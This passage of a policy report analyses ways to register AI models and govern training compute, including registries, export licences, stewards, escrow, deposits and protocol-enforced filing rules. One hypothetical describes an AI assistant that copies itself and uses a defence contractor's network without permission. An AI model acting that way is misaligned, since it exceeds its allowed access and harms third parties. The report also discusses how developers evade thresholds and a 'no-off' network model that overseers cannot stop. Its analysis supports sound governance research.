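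A collective is harder to detect. Each of the 200 contributors in the New York example provides 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the European threshold, so a supplier watching for 10²⁵ FLOP would have no reason to report any of them. Developers can also deliberately split work so that each part stays under a reporting threshold. Kryś and colleagues think such splitting would be hard to detect unless cloud companies shared information with one another. In 2025 they judged that work on customer checks and monitoring was moving too slowly.

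### Registering chips and clusters

Customer checks don't cover developers who own their hardware. A chip registry would cover them by requiring owners to report when they acquire, transfer or scrap an advanced chip. The seller could make the first entry, recording who bought the chip.

The registry would be more useful if it also recorded where the chips were. In one proposed method, a trusted server sends a chip a challenge that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 2 milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres. Another proposal, offline licensing, would make a chip stop working unless the authorities periodically renewed its licence. Chips now in use lack these mechanisms, and many could not have them added later. Building a meter into new chips to count their operations would take even longer. *Hardware-Level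 Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, and four more years before enough of the new chips were in use.

Cluster registration needs no new hardware. The owner of a cluster, a group of connected chips that work together, would register it once it passed a certain size. President Biden's 2023 order set the reporting threshold at 10²⁰ operations a second, which takes about 101,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A 2025 proposal by Scher and colleagues for an international treaty to restrict AI training would set it at the equivalent of 16 H100s.

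*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) tests whether even the lower line would be enough. Rahman, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, simulated a wealthy developer trying to avoid regulation by using only clusters below the treaty proposal's line, connected over ordinary internet links for up to two years. This developer could match a centralised run of 10²⁵ FLOP with about $31 million of hardware. Matching 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in New York and California, would cost $3.8 billion.

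Those prices buy less than they suggest. Rahman adjusts the raw number of operations twice:

quality-adjusted compute = operations performed × η × χ

Here η is the share of the work that remains useful after the losses from training in separate places, and χ is a factor that falls below 1 when the model is too small for the amount of training it receives. For the $31 million run, η is 0.37 and χ is 0.625, so the machines would perform about 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP to produce a model that an efficient data centre could match with 6.4 × 10²⁴. The $3.8 billion run would produce a model about as good as a centralised one trained with 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a fifth of the target.

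The European and American thresholds count operations, regardless of how efficiently the developer uses them. A distributed run would therefore cross the European threshold well before it matched a centralised run of 10²⁵ FLOP, and crossing it would cost less than $31 million. Rahman's prices are a better estimate of what it costs to build a capable model in secret than of what it costs to break a filing rule.

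The estimates are also uncertain. Rahman fitted the main efficiency factors to experiments with models of at most 16 billion parameters and at most 16 copies training together, and the largest simulated runs far exceed both. The simulation assumes that the developer never runs out of good training data. Rahman considers the general finding robust, but acknowledges that the extra costs make evasion unattractive at present.

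### What Rahman would do about evasion

Rahman recommends counting memory as well as speed, because memory limits how large a model a machine can hold. Owners would register any cluster that was faster than 16 H100s or had more memory than they do (1,280 gigabytes). This would raise the cost of an unregistered 10²⁵ FLOP model by about half and require roughly five times as many sites for the same quality.

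More sites require more staff, any of whom might report an illegal training run. Rahman proposes paying people who do, on the model of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the resulting penalty. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the Senate has passed, would do the same for breaches of chip export rules. Investigators could also audit organisations suspected of hiding large purchases of computing equipment. Short-notice inspections would help too, since evidence at one site might lead to the others. The United States and Russia allowed each other 18 such inspections of nuclear facilities a year between 2011 and 2022.

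Rahman rates whistleblowing and a chip registry with location checks as highly effective against private developers. The ratings fall to medium for the registry and low for whistleblowing against governments, because a programme run by one country cannot easily reach insiders in another. Rahman rejects monitoring internet traffic as ineffective and capping connection speeds as an extreme burden on everyone else.

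These measures suit developers that are hiding, which most known collectives are not. The Covenant-72B project recruited participants publicly, so an informant had little to reveal about the run's existence, although a reward might have persuaded someone to identify a participant. Whistleblowers who worked on the training may also know what data went into the model, which hardware records don't show.

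### Would a cluster threshold catch one Covenant-72B peer?

Rahman's figures for a rack of 72 chips from the B200's generation imply that each chip can perform 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second and has 192 gigabytes of memory. Lidin and colleagues expected each peer to have at least eight B200s, which together would provide 1.8 × 10¹⁶ operations a second and 1,536 gigabytes of memory.

| Threshold for registering a cluster | Level | One peer as a share of it |
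|---|---|---|
| Biden's 2023 order | 10²⁰ operations a second | 0.018% |
| Treaty proposal | 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations a second | 114% |
| Rahman's memory line | 1,280 gigabytes | 120% |

A threshold set for frontier laboratories would not cover the peer. Reaching the level in Biden's order would take about 5,600 such peers in one cluster, and Covenant-72B had an average of 24.4 active at a time, in separate places. The peer would only just exceed the lower thresholds.

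They would also catch many people who have nothing to do with large models. A peer working alone at the pace of Covenant-72B's peers would need nearly 90 years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the world had AI chips equivalent to 15.7 million H100s. Those chips could have formed at most about 155 clusters at the level in Biden's order, or about 980,000 clusters of 16 H100s each. The true number of small clusters would be far lower because the largest companies own so many of the chips, but a registry would still have to deal with universities, hospitals and startups.

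Rahman expects the proposed threshold of 1,280 gigabytes of memory to place little burden on small users, since research workstations and standard eight-chip servers would fall well below it. Rahman's example of an eight-chip server has 640 gigabytes, but a server with eight B200s exceeds the threshold. Rahman also writes that only clusters with 4,000 gigabytes or more would have to register, which contradicts the proposed threshold. A fixed threshold will cover more ordinary servers as owners replace their chips. Raising it would exempt those servers, but would also let developers do more training without registering.

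The burden on a small owner depends mostly on what is required after filing. Sixteen H100s with their servers and networking cost about $800,000 at Rahman's prices, and an owner who can afford that can report an address and a number of chips. The treaty proposal would also require monitoring of registered clusters, and monitoring or repeated inspections could be expensive for a small laboratory. A registry could limit the burden by requiring only the owner, location and hardware unless officials had reason to ask for more.

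Registration would not by itself have revealed that the peer was helping to train Covenant-72B. If the peer had rented its chips, the cloud company would have filed the registration and might not have mentioned the peer. Officials could use a cluster registry to check an address they already had, but they would still need other evidence to connect the machines to a particular training run.

### Licences for remote use of American chips

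The United States has used export licences to put pressure on suppliers. These go further than a registration duty, but an application can give officials information about a developer without the developer's cooperation. A January 2026 rule on chip exports to China and Macau, published in the Federal Register, requires applicants to list remote users who are located, or have a parent company, in China, Russia or six other places. If the recipient rents out computing, the applicant must also verify that weights trained on the chips will not go to users who are not on the licence, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*.

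For years, a Chinese company could rent chips abroad that it could not import. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, concluded in 2009 and reaffirmed in 2014 that providing computing over the internet was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) said in its announcement that the rule would bring controls on remote access closer to those on physical shipments.

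Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) explains that a company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to certain foreign companies. The rule covers customers with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. It applies anywhere in the world and covers later changes of use. Data centres already providing such services have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

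The rule defines significant computing power as more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, added up across data centres that work as one. A chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. By Rahman's figures, a B200 has about 36,000 units, so the threshold is roughly 333 B200s, or 42 Covenant-72B peers. The peers active in an average round would have reached only 59% of the threshold, even if they had all been in a single data centre. If 40% of the chips' peak speed were useful, a customer at the threshold would need just over a year to train a model with 10²⁵ FLOP.

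This rule targets foreign developers. Italy had little leverage over DeepSeek, but a data centre operator in Malaysia that wants more American chips has good reason to care about American law. Few other governments could copy the approach, since it depends on controlling the supply of chips. It also does little to reach collectives or unknown developers, because it depends on where a company has its headquarters, and they may not have a headquarters.

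The rule is a weak basis for a registry because it restricts access to chips without requiring anyone to describe a model. A Chinese laboratory that loses its rented chips has no more reason than before to file in Washington. BIS could make the licence conditional on a description of the customer's models, which the supplier would have to get from the laboratory. The November rule instead shifted the controls further towards hardware by formally removing a category that an earlier rule had created to control exports of model weights.

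### Hosting sites

A law could also require hosting sites to collect a name and a statement of training compute before they publish a large model's weights. The site knows which account uploaded the files and how many people downloaded them, so this would mainly help with developers who use a pseudonym. It would help less with collectives, since one member can upload for everyone, and a developer abroad could choose a foreign site. Hosts are not providers under the European Commission's guidelines, so in Europe the duty would need new rules. Storage companies could also be required to file. The peers that trained Covenant-72B exchanged updates through Cloudflare accounts. Cloudflare could have reported who held the accounts, but probably not what each peer's chips had done. Neither duty would stop people from sharing weights directly, and hosting sites would have to question many harmless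 uploaders to find the few whose models mattered.

### Whether compute is still a usable lever

Before co-writing the Carnegie paper on regulating large companies, Ball was sceptical of this whole approach in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* (2024). As compute gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers more developers every year. If legislators raise it, they miss smaller models that have become just as capable. Governments also use a threshold to exempt small customers from customer checks, but everyone else can use it to work out how to avoid them. Ball feared that such controls would drive much of AI development into secrecy.

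Ball was unsure in 2024 whether developers could split training among data centres owned by different companies, or use different kinds of chip in one run. Covenant-72B and INTELLECT-1 have since combined computers from many owners, and Rahman cites research in which mixing chip types did not make the model worse. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* counts distributed training among the main threats to regulation based on compute. It adds that governments have limited time to act, because hardware controls are easiest to introduce while a few companies make nearly all the advanced chips.

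Kryś and colleagues argue that export controls remain relevant, because decentralized training methods change how developers arrange their chips without reducing the number they need. Epoch AI thinks decentralized projects are unlikely to gather as much compute as the leading companies this decade. If compute for both groups kept growing at the rates Epoch measured, the decentralized projects would take about five and a half years to catch up.

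Both sides can be right because they are talking about different models. Compute gives regulators strong control over the largest training runs, which need data centres visible from satellites, but the companies behind those runs could register anyway. The European threshold is much lower, and according to Rahman, a developer could reach it with a few tens of millions of dollars and no large data centre. For the hard cases in this range, hardware rules would help most with a developer who rents openly from one supplier and least with a group that uses many owners' machines.

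### What a hardware record leaves out

Suppose a cloud company reports that a customer used 6.9 million chip-hours. The customer might have trained one model with 10²⁵ FLOP or ten with 10²⁴, or spent most of the time answering users' questions with someone else's model. A classifier might rule out the last possibility, but the record would not give the number of parameters or tokens, the data source or any safety test results. Of the items that McKernon and colleagues wanted in a registry, the record would show only the hardware used and an upper limit on the compute.

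Published weights do not carry the serial numbers of the chips that produced them. Officials looking at an unclaimed model would have to search the records for a customer with enough chip-hours at about the right time, and several might fit. Cryptographic proof of training could eventually link a model to the computation behind it, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* places this among the least mature of the 20 mechanisms it reviews. For now, an official who finds a likely customer has to ask that customer what it trained.

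## Proposals to register a steward, a pseudonym or a training protocol

Hardware records can lead officials to a customer, but someone on the project still has to describe the model. A project with no obvious company to do this could file under a pseudonym or name an organisation to file for it. It could also use training software that pays contributors only if somebody has published a record.

### The steward in European software law

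The EU's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) already creates a light role of this kind for free software. The Act sets security requirements for hardware and software on the EU market and puts most of the duties on manufacturers. Many of their products contain open-source code from projects that sell nothing. The Act treats such code as commercial only if its maker earns money from it, and donations accepted without aiming to make a profit do not count. Without a further rule, nobody would be responsible for free code that thousands of companies rely on.

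The Act therefore gives some duties to an "open-source software steward". Article 3(14) defines this as a legal person, other than a manufacturer, that systematically supports the development of particular open-source products over time and keeps them viable. The products must be intended for commercial use, for example as components of something a company sells. Under the Act's preamble, stewards include certain foundations, and support includes hosting a project's code or steering its development.

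An individual cannot be a steward, because "legal person" in the definition means an organisation. OSADL's *What are “Open Source Stewards” in the scope of the CRA?* gives the same interpretation. The Act also does not apply to people who contribute code to a project that is not their responsibility. A lone programmer who gives software away may therefore have no duties under the Act.

Stewards must adopt and document a cybersecurity policy, according to SpringLex's *Article 24 Obligations of open-source software stewards*. The policy must encourage secure development and the effective handling and voluntary reporting of vulnerabilities. Authorities cannot fine a steward for any breach of the Act and, according to the preamble, member states should not impose other financial penalties instead.

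Nobody knows yet how well this works, because most of the Act applies only from 11 December 2027. Rybczynska noted in *Understanding Open Source Stewards and the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025) that no earlier law had formally defined the role and that many questions remained about its responsibilities. The European Commission adopted non-binding guidance on the Act in July 2026, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026).

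### What a steward for models would need

The AI Act leaves open whether volunteers who publish a model for free have any duties. A similar role would help, because a steward would have to file whether or not the project was a business.

The European definition would exclude individuals and groups without a legal entity. If the six universities in the earlier example set up an association to train their model, it could be a steward. The researcher who recruits volunteers online could not, because the researcher is an individual, and neither could the 200 contributors unless they first formed a legal entity such as the one Wyoming offers. A version for models should therefore accept individuals as stewards and require any group above the compute threshold to appoint one.

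Stewardship would also have to start earlier, because a training group may disperse once it has published its model, whereas a software foundation may look after the same code for decades. The group should name its steward before training begins, and the steward should keep the records for a fixed period afterwards.

A model's steward would also need to know more than a software foundation does. A foundation can write a security policy without knowing who wrote each line of code, but a steward would have to report the model's parameters, training tokens and data sources. Contributors would have to supply their share of this information during training. A steward appointed only after a contest like Teutonic's would have to ask the participants for it.

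Contributors would have good reason to accept the arrangement if the law made the steward responsible for the filing and protected everyone else. A contributor who only lent a computer would not face the liability that apparently deterred Ooki DAO's members from appearing in court. It is harder to see why anyone would agree to be the steward. Exempting stewards from fines for honest mistakes would help. If the project wanted business users, so would McKernon and colleagues' rule that businesses may use only registered models.

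Legislators should not copy the European ban on fines in full, though, because a steward who could never be fined would lose nothing by inventing a model's token count. Outsiders can inspect open-source code, but they cannot work out a token count from a model's weights.

The main danger is that a project could set up a steward with an address but no records, which would reply promptly to officials but give them no useful information. To avoid heavier duties, a company might also pay a foundation to train a model. The Cyber Resilience Act bars manufacturers from being stewards, and a law on models would need to bar anyone who directs a model's training and makes money from the model. Covenant AI, which earned income from its subnets, would probably have been a provider and not a steward.

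A developer who wants to remain unknown will not volunteer for a role that requires a public name.

### A legal name held in escrow

An anonymous developer could register under a pseudonym while a third party held the legal name. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a registry with some of these features, but for AI agents (programs that act on a user's behalf) rather than model developers.

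Arbel and colleagues imagine a person who asks an AI assistant to speed up a home internet connection. The assistant starts 17 copies of itself and consults agents from other companies, and together they use a defence contractor's network without permission. By the time the FBI arrives three months later, some of the agents no longer exist. Arbel and colleagues call connecting each action to a responsible human "thin" identification. "Thick" identification sorts the agents themselves into lasting units with coherent goals, so that the law can penalise the right one.

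Their solution to both is the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AIs run. A public registry would list each A-corp with a public key, a number anyone can use to check a digital signature. An agent would sign its actions with a matching private key, and a bank or shop could check the signature against the registry in well under a second. The shop would learn that a registered company stood behind the purchase, but not normally the owner's name, which investigators could obtain through legal process. Arbel and colleagues compare this to a card payment, where the merchant checks the card and the bank knows the customer.

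The comparison does not quite fit the rest of their plan, because they also want A-corps to record changes of ownership publicly, as buyers of land do. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026) repeats this requirement. A shopkeeper could then look up the owners. A registry for pseudonymous developers would have to keep its ownership records sealed.

With that change, the method could work for models. The developer would show identity documents to an escrow holder, such as a notary or a bank. The escrow holder would confirm to the registry that a real and reachable person controlled a particular key, and the developer would sign the registration and every later update with that key. Officials could send questions through the escrow holder, and a court could order the name released if the filing was false or the model caused serious harm.

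Hu and Rong object that an A-corp gives officials someone to hold responsible without giving that person any power to stop the agents. They suggest that the owners may just take the blame for a system they cannot control. As with open-weight releases, this lack of control matters much less for registration. A model registry needs only enough identifying information to find a person who knows how the model was trained.

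Unlike a confidential filing, escrow never gives the government a list of names that it could leak or misuse. But it is slower, because an official with an urgent safety question would have to rely on the escrow holder to pass on a message, or wait for a court order. The scheme also fails if the developer uses forged documents or picks a holder in a country whose courts will not enforce such an order.

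Arbel and colleagues doubt that people would adopt their scheme voluntarily, even with limited liability as a reward. An agent can injure a stranger who had no chance to check its credentials, and some agents will present false ones. Some customers want anonymity themselves, and others would rather not ask for credentials. Arbel and colleagues therefore want the law to require both registration and checking, possibly with joint liability for businesses that fail to check. A model registry would need similar pressure on businesses, because a company that has found a good free model has little reason to ask who made it.

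A personhood credential would reveal even less. It would prove, without giving a name, that its holder was a real person who held no other such credential. It could be built with zero-knowledge proofs. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) explains that these let people prove they know a secret without disclosing it. Covenant AI could have used such credentials to find out whether its 70 or more identities each belonged to a different person. But officials couldn't use the credential alone to identify anyone to question or fine, so it would have to be combined with escrow or with money.

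### A deposit that the developer can lose

A refundable deposit gives developers something to lose even if nobody learns their names. Arbel and colleagues rely on a similar idea for thick identification. AI agents need money and computing power to achieve anything, and the A-corp would own both. A court could therefore influence whichever agents ran the company by taking its property, without working out how many there were.

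*Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, 2024) describes a decentralized training system in which contributors put down a small deposit before submitting an update to the model. Other participants occasionally redo the calculation, and the contributor loses the deposit if the update was wrong.

A registry could take a deposit from each pseudonymous developer and keep it if the filing proved false. To deter lying, it would need

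deposit > saving from a false filing ÷ chance of detection

Suppose a developer has trained a model just over a legal compute threshold, and an honest filing would require $400,000 of safety tests. Understating the compute would avoid the tests, but officials would catch the lie 30% of the time. The deposit must then exceed about $1.33 million for the expected loss from forfeiting it to outweigh the savings. The registry holds the deposit for two years, during which the developer forgoes the 5% a year it could have earned on the money.

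| Developer's choice | Expected cost with a $1 million deposit | Expected cost with a $1.5 million deposit |
|---|---|---|
| Register honestly | $400,000 + $100,000 = $500,000 | $400,000 + $150,000 = $550,000 |
| Register falsely | $300,000 + $100,000 = $400,000 | $450,000 + $150,000 = $600,000 |
| Stay unregistered and unidentified | $0 | $0 |

Lying is the cheaper way to register under the smaller deposit but not under the larger one. The larger deposit also adds $50,000 to the cost of registering honestly, while not registering still costs nothing. A higher deposit therefore makes filings more accurate but reduces the number of people who file. The developer will register only if registration is worth at least $550,000, perhaps because business customers or hosting sites require it. Someone who gives weights away and wants no customers may gain nothing from registering.

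The 30% chance of detection is also optimistic. Long's participants can check a calculation by repeating it, but officials cannot work out a token count that way without the training records. If officials caught only one lie in 20, the deposit would have to exceed $8 million, more than half the roughly $14 million cost of training a model at the EU's notification threshold. Few individuals could afford to tie up that much money, and an honest developer would worry about losing it over a mistake.

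Deposits might work for facts that officials can check from the files, such as the number of parameters, or for a promise to answer messages within a week. They are a poor way to establish what data went into a model.

### Hu and Rong's case for rules in the software

A steward, an escrowed name and a deposit all depend on a person deciding to come forward. Hu and Rong propose building the rules into the technical system so that nobody has to. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

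1. Fines, licences and safety mandates all work by instructing a person.
2. Decentralized AI may have no such person, or only one who has lost control of the system.
3. The design of a system can limit what people do without instructing anyone. A barrier down the middle of a road keeps cars apart whether or not the drivers know the law.
4. A protocol, the set of technical rules that a network's software follows, can therefore make a forbidden action fail instead of punishing it afterwards.
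5. Someone has to build and maintain the protocol, and these people are fewer and easier to find than its users.
6. Governments and the public should therefore concentrate on what goes into the protocol.

The fourth step uses a distinction from the philosopher John Searle. A regulative rule governs something people could do without the rule, as a speed limit governs driving. A constitutive rule defines the activity itself, as the rules of chess define a legal move. A payment that breaks a blockchain's rules is like an illegal chess move, because the network does not count it as a payment.

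Hu and Rong cite two draft Ethereum standards as early examples. ERC-8004 would create registries of AI agents' identities and reputations, and an agent would have to register to build a reputation or be found by others through the system. ERC-8183 would hold payment for a job until an evaluator confirmed the work. Both standards cover business between agents, not training runs.

The second step is the weakest if it is meant to cover decentralized AI in general. Covenant-72B had a named coordinator and most of the necessary records. Hu and Rong also go too far in calling protocol "the only modality with direct regulatory purchase" on such systems. They themselves cite research by Cristodaro and colleagues showing that sanctions sharply reduced the use of Tornado Cash because the companies around it complied. Ordinary law had this effect without reaching the service's users or changing its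 software, which kept running.

The fifth step also returns to instructing people. Hu and Rong acknowledge this but argue that it is an improvement, because officials would deal with a few software maintainers instead of thousands of unknown users. This is a reasonable argument, but the step would help only governments with some influence over the maintainers.

### A filing rule inside a training run

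Covenant-72B's software could have enforced such a rule by withholding participants' pay unless the blockchain held a current record of the model's design, its data sources and a contact for the organiser.

It could also have kept a running total of compute. On the standard settings, an average round added about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP of accepted work. If the rule had required a new record after every 10²³ FLOP, one would have been due about every 17 days. Participants would have wanted the record up to date because their pay depended on it, so no official would have had to send a reminder.

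A training protocol could confirm that the organiser had signed a statement about the data, but not that the statement was true. Allen and colleagues explain a similar limit on oracles, the components that bring outside information into a blockchain. An oracle can confirm that a weather report came from a particular website, but not that it is raining. The protocol could require an independent evaluator to confirm the organiser's statement, but the registry would then have to identify the evaluator and decide whether to trust that person.

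Better proofs of computation would help with the running total. In 2024, Long reported that no effective method of producing them existed for the largest models, partly because rounding gives slightly different results for the same calculation on different machines. Even with such a method, a proof that the machines had processed a trillion tokens would not show whether the organiser had any right to use the text.

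The more basic weakness is that anyone can copy open-source training code and delete the rule. This need not take long, since Steeves relaunched Covenant AI's old subnet in a new form within four days. But a copy of the software would not come with Bittensor's money, so a group that left the network would need another way to pay for its chips. A filing rule would therefore have the most effect on runs that depend on an established network for payment, while volunteers and wealthy sponsors could ignore it.

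Hu and Rong call this "enforcement migration" and accept that it is a serious risk. They consider it manageable because there are relatively few builders to coordinate. But an authority would have to persuade the builders of every attractive network to adopt the rule, and each network could win participants by refusing.

### Who may write the rule

Whoever writes a rule that nobody can break has a lot of power. Hu and Rong fear "technocratic capture", in which software developers and standards bodies make political decisions without answering to the public. They set four conditions for acceptable rules, and Bittensor would have trouble meeting several of them.

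The rule is legitimate only if someone with proper authority approves it. A vote of token holders is a doubtful source of that authority, because the wealthy have more votes and people affected by the model may have none. On Bittensor, token holders did not have a vote.

Contestability means that people can challenge and change a rule. If the European Commission's draft threshold of 10²² FLOP had been permanently fixed in a protocol's code, the protocol would now require records for models trained with only a tenth of the compute in the final guidelines' threshold.

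Transparency requires published code and a plain explanation of what the rule does and what trade-offs it involves. This is the easiest condition for a filing rule to meet.

Non-domination means that no person or group can use control of the protocol to exercise arbitrary power over everyone else. This is hard to combine with contestability, because anyone who can update a threshold can probably also remove the rule or use it against a rival. Public notice and a delay before each change would reduce the danger. Hu and Rong also suggest expiry dates for rules.

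Allen and colleagues found in August 2026 that decentralized governance had "yet to see real adoption in the mainstream AI community". They also note that many cryptocurrency projects are decentralized in name only. That would make it easier for a registry to find someone to contact.

### Long's claim that decentralized training is safer

These proposals assume that decentralized training makes oversight harder. Long argues that decentralized training would lower the overall risk from the most advanced models. Long has an interest in that conclusion as an employee of Pluralis Research, which develops decentralized training.

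In Long's "Protocol Learning" design, contributors supply computing power and receive part ownership of the model. As in the *Unextractable Protocol Models* design, no participant has the complete weights, and assembling a usable copy would take more computing power than retraining the model. The network can therefore charge users and pay its contributors.

Long expects several benefits. A few companies would no longer control the technology, and the race between them would slow because cooperation would produce better models. The design and data would be public, so outsiders could look for deliberate sabotage. Nobody could take the weights and remove the safety training, as people can with open-weight models.

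The argument about public data would matter most to a registry, because officials could fill in much of an entry themselves. But decentralized projects can choose not to make their records public. Teutonic-I's organisers, for example, did not identify its datasets. The argument about safety training does not apply to Covenant-72B, because its weights are public.

The claim about the race depends on scale. Long points out that Bitcoin's computers used about 17 gigawatts on average in 2022, roughly 70 times what 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would draw. This shows that payment can attract a lot of hardware, although Bitcoin machines cannot train models. The same has not yet happened for AI. *Alternatives to Concentrated AI*, an October 2026 report from the Decentralization Research Center, found that training at the largest scale remained concentrated. Even a successful network might only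 add another competitor to the race.

### The no-off problem

Long considers the "no-off problem" the most significant long-term risk of Protocol Learning. A company can switch off its servers, but a model spread across a network keeps running as long as enough machines stay online. To stop it, nearly all the participants would have to leave within a short time, even though the model was earning them money and newcomers could replace them.

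Long counts it as a safety benefit that nobody can extract the network's weights, because criminals then cannot modify them privately. But the organisers cannot take the weights back either. Registration would not solve that problem, though a registry could record who had organised the network before anyone needed to stop it. Long does not measure the benefit against the problem, so the conclusion that overall risk would fall is a judgment.

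Long suggests that, as an emergency measure, outsiders could ruin a model still in training by joining the run in large numbers and deliberately submitting bad updates, though they would lose their deposits. This works only if the network checks only some updates. If it could easily verify every update, it would reject the bad ones, and Long thinks the only option left might be to cut the physical communication lines.

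Better verification would therefore make a registry's compute figures more reliable, but it would also remove a way to stop a dangerous run. A protocol could instead include an agreed procedure for halting payments, but someone would need the power to use it, and contributors would have to accept that before joining.
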